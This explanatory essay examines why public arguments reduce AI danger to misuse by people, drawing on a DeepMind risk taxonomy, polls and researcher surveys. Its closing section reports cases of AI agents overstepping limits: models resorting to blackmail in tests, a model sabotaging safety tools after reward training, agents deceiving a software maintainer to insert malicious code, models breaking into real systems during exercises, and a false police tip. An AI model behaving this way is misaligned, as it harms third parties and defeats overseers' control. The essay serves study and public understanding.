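# Why public arguments about AI danger reduce it to misuse by people

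## What it means to reduce AI risk to misuse

A person can deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm, for example by committing fraud or breaking into a computer network. This is called misuse. A system can also cause harm that nobody intended. Its training may have given it aims its makers didn't intend, it may lack a fact it needed, or its makers may have rushed it to market because a rival was about to do the same. Some public arguments about AI danger treat misuse as the whole of AI risk, or as the only part worth acting on. This is the *reduction to misuse*. Such arguments often refer to "bad actors", the people, groups or states that commit misuse, and to keeping AI out of their hands.

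Critics tend to describe the reduction of AI risk to misuse as a lay view, held by the general public, journalists and officials who do not specialise in AI. But some experts argue the same way, and even AI researchers use the word "misuse" loosely.

### One hospital, four causes

On 26 October 2026 a cyberattack forced the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at its more than 30 clinics (ABC News, *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics*, 2026). The system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma center, so for some hours New Mexico had no emergency department able to treat the most severe injuries. Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that a new ransomware gang (criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment)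 had claimed the attack and that everything was working again by Wednesday, and neither this article nor ABC's mentions AI.

Now suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, had broken in. The ambulances would turn away whatever the cause, but there are at least four possible causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, divides the dangers of highly capable AI into four areas, which supply the definitions used here.

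A criminal may have told the agent to break into the hospital's network and lock its records, wording the request to get past the developer's safeguards. This would be **misuse**, where the user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.

Or a security company gave the agent a legitimate job, testing the defences of a firm that handles hospital billing. The agent could not get in directly, worked out that the hospital's network connected to the firm's, and went through the hospital, knocking out servers on the way. Its logs show it had registered the hospital as off limits. No human wanted this, so it is a case of **misalignment**, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

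The same agent might do the same job with an out-of-date list of addresses. One block on the list now belongs to the hospital, but the agent has no information showing this, so it attacks the wrong machines. That is a **mistake**, because the agent did not know its actions would cause harm.

In the final example, four companies sell such agents. All of them want another six months of testing, but each fears losing customers to the others if it waits, so all release early. Within weeks, one of the agents shuts down a hospital. This is **structural risk**, meaning harm that arises from many parties interacting and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

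Shah and colleagues sort harms by "which actor, if any, has bad intent" because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse, vet who gets access, watch for suspicious use and guard the model against theft. Most of these measures would miss a misaligned agent whose user is a legitimate customer with a legitimate request. For misalignment, the paper proposes better oversight during training and, in case training fails, treating the system like an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limited permissions. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged release and checking actions before they take effect, deals with most mistakes. Structural risks call for norms and institutions that no single developer can supply.

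Shah and colleagues count harm as "knowingly" caused, and so as misaligned, when it has an "intrinsic reason", a factor present in the system or its training process that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be conscious, malicious or able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to detect it in the model's internal activity. A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, whereas a chatbot that jokes about death to someone who is, unknown to it, at a funeral has made a mistake. The two hospital stories about the security company therefore differ only in what information the agent had, and an investigator who could not inspect the agent might be unable to tell them apart.

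The paper also warns that the areas overlap. Its example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The New Mexico attack, an ordinary crime, may also have combined intended and unintended harm. Greig reported that the gang apologised, offered free decryption keys and claimed not to have known that the machines served patients, while still asking people for $2,500 to destroy their stolen data. The claim is self-serving, but if it is true, the gang intended to extort money and did not intend to divert ambulances.

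### Other ways to sort the same harms

The DeepMind scheme grew out of a simpler one. By 2019 analysts mostly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division left out structure. (Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper.) They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through punishments for culprits and guidelines for engineers.

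They illustrated this with the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Better vision software would not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The example is less structural than it looks, because identifiable people decided to switch off the brake, and many would call that negligence.

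Negligence is hard to place in any scheme that sorts harms by intent. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. So a harm can be someone's fault without being misuse, and much of the confusion about bad actors comes from treating the two as the same.

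Others have worked upwards from recorded cases. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew six mechanisms from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer builds the system to do harm;
- AI misuse, where only the user means harm;
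- attacks on AI systems.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight, where the person supposed to check the system does not catch the problem;
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it.

The DeepMind definition requires misuse to go against the developer's intent, so it excludes harm by design, such as an app built to produce fake nude images. Public arguments rarely separate harm by design from misuse, and the broader sense of misuse, any deliberate use of AI to cause harm, covers both.

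Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was involved in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional. In 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, but both are intentional, so this does not affect the main result. Two biases do affect it, in opposite directions. The database depends on press reports, which probably over-represent human misuse, while Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional when the evidence on intent was unclear.

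In one typical failure, an Arkansas algorithm that allotted home-care hours to disabled people miscalculated the hours for more than 19 percent of them because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Such cases show that AI can cause harm nobody intended, but they are poor evidence about an agent that pursues its own aims.

Applied to the hospital, the three schemes come out like this:

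| What happened | Shah and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal ordered the attack | Misuse | Misuse | AI misuse, or harm by design if someone built the agent for crime |
| The agent knowingly overstepped a legitimate task | Misalignment | Accident | AI failure |
| The agent worked from a stale list | Mistake | Accident | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of human oversight |
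| Rival firms released too early | Structural risk | Structure | No mechanism of its own |

The last row has a gap because Hoffmann traces events from deployment to harm, and the firms' race happened before deployment. Only the DeepMind scheme distinguishes an agent that knew from one that did not.

### Loss of control

The term "loss of control" describes a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, without specifying how it arose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a malfunction, along with unreliability, and separately from malicious use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". An incident from which a hospital recovers in two days would not meet this definition. The European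 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the code covers any danger that arises when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control. Yet California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the incidents that developers of the most capable models should report, and the EU code, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, lists it among the risks that companies should assess and reduce. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the confusion to the lack of an account of control itself. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption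 alone, without any AI system gaining it. New Mexico's hospital, for example, briefly lost some control in October, with no reported involvement of AI. The definition seems too broad to pick out what most people fear, but it does separate losing control of a machine from losing control of the things people need.

Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Suppose the criminal's agent copies itself to other computers and the criminal can no longer control it. Arresting the criminal would not stop the agent, even though the criminal's misuse started the problem.

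### Misuse as a frame

Researchers on political communication call the choice between such accounts framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

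A misuse frame does the same for the hospital. The problem is a crime, the cause is a gang, the gang is wicked, and the remedy is to catch it and keep powerful AI away from others like it. The case of the security company's agent is harder to frame this way. The cause is something in the agent's training that the developer may be unable to identify, and it is unclear whom to condemn. Entman allowed that a frame may lack some of the four parts, so a misalignment frame is still possible, but it would probably be less complete.

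A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. Both wordings were accurate. A report on hospital hackers can likewise be entirely accurate and still give readers no reason to wonder what the AI agent might have done without the hackers.

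A single word can carry a frame. In the question "How do we prevent the misuse of AI?", the word "misuse" implies that the user is the cause of the danger. But Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence its audience, because people interpret the text through their existing beliefs. Counting misuse frames in newspapers therefore cannot establish that readers think of AI risk as misuse.

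### Three claims of different strength

Someone who says the real danger of AI is bad actors may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The mildest claim is that misuse is the *largest* risk. This only ranks the risks, so a person can believe it and still worry about all the others. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious use takes up 26 of the 52 pages in the chapter on risks, though page counts reflect how much there is to report more than how large a danger is. Specialists do not all rank misuse first. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and they describe their greatest concern as a form of misalignment in which a system hides its own aims from its overseers.

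The stronger claim that misuse is the *only* risk is false if taken literally, as Hoffmann's sample shows. Its defenders can limit it to severe harms, for which there is little evidence, or use the tool argument, which holds that AI has no will of its own, so any danger must come from the people who use it.

Another claim is that misuse is the only risk *government should act on*. This claim is about law and institutions, so incident counts do little to support or refute it. A person can accept that the security company's agent is a real hazard and still think that its developer has strong commercial reasons to fix it, or that courts know how to handle criminals but legislators do not know how to write a rule about a machine's aims. Hoffmann concedes that a motivated culprit gives policy a specific target, while unintentional harms need more complicated measures from more parties. She concludes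 that governments and companies need a wider set of tools.

Strictly speaking, only the second and third claims reduce AI risk to misuse. The ranking becomes a reduction when a speech, news story or bill leaves out the lower-ranked risks without anyone having argued that it should. Leaving out a risk for a stated reason is not a reduction. For example, Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes and structural risks from the scope of their paper, on the grounds that established safety practice handles most mistakes and that a developer can do little alone about structural risks. They still list both as risks.

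## What surveys show about whom or what people fear

Most polls either make people pick one danger or ask about a single danger in isolation, so it is hard to distinguish people who rank misuse as the largest AI risk from people who think it is the only one. Taken together, though, the results put some limits on how common the second view can be among the public.

### People or autonomous agents

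Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, contains the most direct comparison. Pollsters asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Of those surveyed, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. Another 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

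This is weaker evidence than it seems for the critics who think the public blames bad actors, because the question was forced-choice, meaning respondents had to pick one answer even if they held several. Someone who fears criminals slightly more than rogue agents gives the same answer as someone who thinks rogue agents are only fiction.

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which makes 73 percent. A good many people must therefore have chosen misuse and also been concerned about survival, and simple arithmetic gives a minimum. If 52 percent chose misuse, 48 percent did not. Suppose every one of those 48 percent was concerned about survival. They would account for 48 of the 73 points, and the remaining 25 points would have to be people who chose misuse. That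 is 25 out of 52, or about half of everyone who chose it. (In general, if *a* percent of people give one answer and *b* percent give another, at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent give both.)

The true figure is probably higher. It can be as low as 25 points only if everyone with no opinion on the first question is concerned about survival, along with everyone who volunteered that AI would do humanity no harm. If nobody in that last group is concerned, the minimum rises to 27 points. If the people who chose misuse were as likely as everyone else to be concerned about survival, the overlap would be 38 points, or almost three-quarters of them.

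The calculation is valid only if both percentages describe the same population. Quinnipiac reports both for all adults and mentions no split sample. Even if random halves of the sample had each answered one question, the minimum would still roughly hold, because both halves would represent the same public. Rounding could move the minimum by a point, and sampling error could move it by somewhat more. The minimum applies only to concern of any strength. For the 38 percent who were very concerned, the calculation gives no minimum above zero, because 52 and 38 add up to less than 100.

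A bigger problem is that we don't know how people understood the survival question. A future AI system could threaten human survival because it had escaped control, or because a terrorist had used it to design a virus. Some of the people who gave both answers may therefore fear only misuse, in its most extreme form. If "threaten human survival" meant AI acting on its own, then at most 27 percent of adults chose misuse and did not share that fear. If it could also mean misuse, all 52 percent may be thinking only of bad actors. On either reading, the 33 percent who picked autonomous agents do not reduce AI danger to misuse.

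That third may also be larger than it would have been a few months earlier. Quinnipiac said its results followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and people tend to name what they have just heard about.

### When people do not have to choose

In the same month, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans worry AI models "will act on their own to harm people". Only a third of adults picked that fear in Quinnipiac's poll, which made them choose one answer. The polls were published less than two weeks apart, so a change in opinion probably explains little of the gap. Someone who fears both criminals and rogue systems has to choose between them for Quinnipiac, and will usually be counted as fearing people, but can still tell CBS that they worry about models acting alone. However, it is easy to say that one worries, so the CBS majority may include many people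 who rarely think about the matter.

A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults had similar results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump voters. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" of it, while 22 percent thought the risk very small or nonexistent. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Here too, respondents could have pictured a person behind the AI, though the wording describes AI itself as destroying humanity. The poll came about a week after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger, so it probably measured fear at a high point.

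Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. That is more than the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but it is harder to interpret. It measures what people want from government, and a person could want human control because they fear a rogue system, do not want software deciding who gets a loan, or just think "human control" sounds good. About as many wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers.

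A poll that made people choose one fear would have recorded only job loss for Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the AP interviewed. He said losing his job was his top concern, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. But he then brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said people relate to it.

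The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternative offered. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster describes asking voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and says they leaned towards the economy. So fear of uncontrolled AI comes second to misuse in one poll and to economic disruption in another. Neither result shows that people think losing control of AI is unimportant, and the two together do not establish whether misuse or economic disruption worries people more.

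### Ratings

A rating scale avoids the problem, because people can give a high score to as many dangers as they like. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans recruited online to rate 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The top three, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. This agrees with Quinnipiac's ranking. But 15 of the 16 concerns averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), including AI outperforming humans in essentially every domain and humans handing more and more control to AI. Only the concern that AI itself might suffer averaged below 2.

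People who worried more about one concern also tended to worry more about the others. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is evidence against the idea that a large part of the public sees misuse as the only danger, since fear of scams would then be a poor guide to fear of ceding control. Some of the correlation may arise because certain people give high scores to every item, and the 403 online volunteers were not a random sample of the country. The list also did not quite cover misalignment, in which a system pursues an aim that its makers did not intend. "Ceding control" suggests people handing decisions to machines, and the study's short definition of "superintelligence" described only a level of ability.

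For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked national samples of about 1,300 adults how AI would affect 13 listed areas of life over the next ten years. Majorities expected harm to personal privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). The items covered what AI might damage but not who or what would cause the damage. Respondents who feared that a thief, a careless company or a malfunctioning chatbot would expose private data would all give the same answer.

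### In their own words

The results differ again when people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, based on a 2025 survey, reports that 57 percent of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Asked for their main reason, 17 percent of this group cited concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent cited its use for nefarious purposes, including crime. Control was thus a more common concern than misuse, the reverse of what Quinnipiac found a year later.

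That reversal is weaker than it looks because the order depends on how Pew's researchers defined the categories. To illustrate the control category, Pew quoted a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI and that the technology would outpace efforts to anticipate its effects. This worry is as much about government as about machines, and someone who holds it could be thinking of criminals the government will fail to stop. Another 18 percent named AI's effect on accurate information. Much misinformation is deliberate, and moving even half of these people into the misuse category would put misuse ahead of control again.

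The most common fear, at 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically. A schoolteacher in her forties worried that children would rely on AI and so never experience the struggle of real learning. This fear fits neither category, since the harm she described involves no bad intent by the child, the company or the software. It is closest to a structural risk, which Quinnipiac did not offer as an answer.

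The percentages are also low because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first. Seventeen percent of 57 percent is roughly a tenth of all adults, far below the 8 in 10 who told AP-NORC that human control was highly important. Most of the other 7 in 10 probably agree with the idea when asked about it but do not think of it unprompted.

Civiqs, an online polling firm, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and got a similar mix of answers. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors use it maliciously, and that it isn't controlled or regulated enough. The debate over bad actors and rogue agents leaves out ordinary mistakes such as inaccuracy.

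When pollsters do ask about unintended harm, most people expect it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 percent expected valuable ones. This is the clearest evidence that the public doesn't think only of bad actors, because the word "unintended" excludes deliberate misuse. But the question covers only science and technology, and the harms people had in mind could be quite small.

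### Changes over time and other countries

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent think it does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier but about the same as the 40 percent of 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The figure in September was 53 percent. Quinnipiac's numbers are higher than Gallup's, probably in part because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which about half do.

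Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30 percent of the 5,154 adults surveyed in July and August 2026 felt angry about AI, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent overall, but it fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans.

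But these all measure general mood. They do not separate fear of people from fear of machines, so nobody can tell from them whether the public was more or less inclined to blame bad actors in 2023 than it is now. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies for *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They found few high-quality tracking studies and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

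There is even less evidence from outside the United States. Dreksler and colleagues concentrated on North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and described the Global South as starkly underrepresented. They also found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries, so Quinnipiac's 52 to 33 result may not hold elsewhere.

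In a 2023 British survey by the Office for National Statistics, people picked from a list the ways AI could have a negative impact on their lives. The three most common choices were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. People usually do all three on purpose, although the one taking the data may be a company. Worse customer service came fourth.

### What AI researchers fear

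The British results come from a comparison in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, at University College London, gave the same list to AI researchers around the world and got the same top three. They had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public. The two groups did differ on benefits, but they mostly agreed on harms.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three for each answer. No category reached 11 percent. The ones that bear most on the reduction to misuse were these:

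| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional use for harm by members of the public or criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Overuse | Relying on AI too much or using it needlessly | 3.3% |
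| Uncritical use | Blind trust in AI, or careless use | 3.0% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

Nearly 25 percent of the answers mentioned at least one of the four kinds of use. The categories of alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. So more than twice as many researchers named what people do with AI as named what AI itself might do. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that this view treats the technology and its creators as neutral and sees the users as the problem. One respondent had no worries about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and feared what people would do with much more stupid systems. Another made the tool argument, worrying about nothing because AI is "just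 a software".

If misuse means only deliberate harm, its lead over AI itself almost disappears. Malicious use is the only category in the table that clearly counts, and its 10.6 percent is about level with the 10.4 percent for AI itself. Adding misinformation (8.8 percent), manipulation (1.9 percent) and fraud (0.9 percent) restores the lead, but much misinformation from AI is simply error. It is fair to conclude that researchers named human use more often, but it is much less clear how much of that use they thought of as deliberate.

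The answers are also vague. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that few respondents described a specific case, leaving it unclear who would do what, or whether they would intend the harm. She observes that misuse is also "frequently referenced, but rarely defined" in policy debates. The example the team printed for its misuse category was "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". The team had defined the category as incorrect or inappropriate use, but "the wrong hands" sounds more like a criminal than a careless office worker, so another coder might have classified the answer as malicious use.

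O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4 percent who named existential risk as a corrective to the attention that media and policymakers give it. The figure shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but not how many worry about it at all, because the question asked for only one thing. A researcher who put misinformation first and loss of control a close second would be counted only under misinformation. About half the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think it inevitable.

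Fewer than 8 percent of the people the team contacted took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in questions about responsibility. Their answers date from mid-2024, when AI agents could do far less on their own than they can now, while the American polls are from 2025 and 2026. The survey therefore cannot be used to tell whether researchers today are more inclined than the public to think of AI danger as misuse.

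Despite a focus on users, two-thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

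## The argument that AI is only a tool, step by step

The AI researcher who worried about nothing because AI is "just a software" was giving a short form of the tool argument. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system does only what people have programmed it or told it to do.
2. It has no will or feelings of its own, so it has no motive to harm anyone.
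3. If something does go wrong, people can always switch it off.
4. Therefore, serious harm from AI needs a person who intends it.

Few people state all four steps. Someone who says that AI is only a machine has stated part of the second and left the listener to fill in the rest. Spelling out every step is useful because each premise can be true or false independently of the others, and the conclusion might not follow even if all three are true.

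### How members of the public put it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it. That year the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the statement and why. Its staff then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the results.

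About 30 of them (8.8 percent) said AI would stay under human control. "AI will always rely on humans," one wrote, and another thought it "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". A third person admitted not fully understanding AI, but could not see why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". About 17 people (5.0 percent) said AI was incapable of such harm, usually because it was not intelligent, conscious or independent enough. One doubted AI would have a reason to take over, since it has no real emotions.

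Rethink Priorities did not code misuse as a theme, so its figures don't show how many of these people took the last step of blaming bad actors, but some did. One respondent thought AI was nowhere near "free-thinking enough to be dangerous", and said the only precaution needed was to tag people who used it fraudulently. Another saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own people than in a rogue system.

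The two themes together cover at most 14 percent of the people who disagreed and 4 percent of everyone surveyed. Far more of those who disagreed (36 percent) said that other problems mattered more. But this was an open question, so some people who accept the tool argument may not have thought to mention it. As Rethink Priorities points out, people can also be wrong about their own reasons. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how many people raise the tool argument unprompted, but the number who would accept it on hearing it could be much larger.

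### How podcast guests put it

Some experts make the same argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) collected what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, including premises the argument needed but the speaker left unstated. Three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found no invented content.

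Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk. The team grouped chains that relied on the same reasoning, and one group, titled "Risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency", is very close to the tool argument. It has eight chains from eight speakers. The first premise is that AI systems are tools that people direct and that have no independent will. The second is that the harms come from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, such as surveillance and weapons. The conclusion is that any danger to civilisation begins with human misuse. Of the 38 groups on the optimistic side of the debate, only one has more speakers, with ten guests who saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

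The separate premises also turn up in other groups, and so do arguments against them. Matched to the four steps, they look roughly like this:

| Step | Chains in favour | Chains against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does what people tell it | AI systems are tools whose autonomy people can limit (3 speakers) | Networked AI systems develop goals that no designer fully understands (2 speakers) |
| 2. AI has no will of its own | Evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, and AI did not evolve (5 speakers) | A very capable system pursues its own objectives, and most possible objectives leave no place for humans (12 speakers) |
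| 3. People can switch it off | People can oversee AI, unplug it or use kill switches (4 speakers) | Self-improving AI evades safeguards and escapes containment (10 speakers) |
| 4. Harm needs human intent | The danger is human misuse (8 speakers) | Technology outruns human oversight, so accidents become more likely as well as abuse (10 speakers) |

The right-hand column lists more speakers, but this means little because one host chose the guests. Most were experts or people close to the field, so we cannot use the table to estimate what the public thinks. It does count against the idea that only people who know nothing about AI make the tool argument.

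Many people on both sides worry about bad actors. Seven pessimistic speakers feared that a few organisations or states would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared that AI would make malevolent people more competent. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two sides disagree about whether misuse "displaces or compounds" the risk from autonomous systems.

The team also looked for the disagreements underlying opposing arguments about existential risk. About 40 percent were about what causes what, 26 percent were about the future, and only 19 percent were about present facts. Two people can therefore agree on everything an AI system did and still disagree about why it did it, which is roughly what happened after several incidents in 2026.

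### Whether AI does only what people tell it

The first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that everything an AI system does results from things people did, such as writing code, choosing training data and typing a request. That is true, but a bridge collapse also results from things people did, even if nobody intended it. The tool argument depends on the stronger claim that an AI system does only what its makers or users intended.

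The stronger claim is roughly right for conventional software, apart from bugs, because a programmer writes rules and the computer follows them. Developers make a language model differently, starting with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. A training program gradually changes the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting text. The developers then set the model tasks and reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. They choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour and have to test the model to find out what it is.

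AI systems sometimes surprise their developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. The company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. International Business Times UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, in which a model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

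One of Rethink Priorities' respondents argued that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does, because most have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. These filters, and Anthropic's statement that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail, are good evidence that developers can influence a model a great deal. But filtering and retraining correct behaviour that developers did not intend, so their success does not show that developers have exact control.

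A person who instructs an AI agent usually names a goal and leaves the means open. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a hacking challenge that the institute set agents on a simulated network in July 2026. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. It says that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

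Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July 2026 the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the record of the most serious incident and rerun the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through. The model did not meaningfully change its behavior when given stronger hints that the targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning a tendency to interpret the evidence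 in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

An incident in Philadelphia is harder to explain as an AI following human instructions than the cases above, which were all hacking exercises where the agents were arguably doing roughly what people had asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson,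 2026) reported a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

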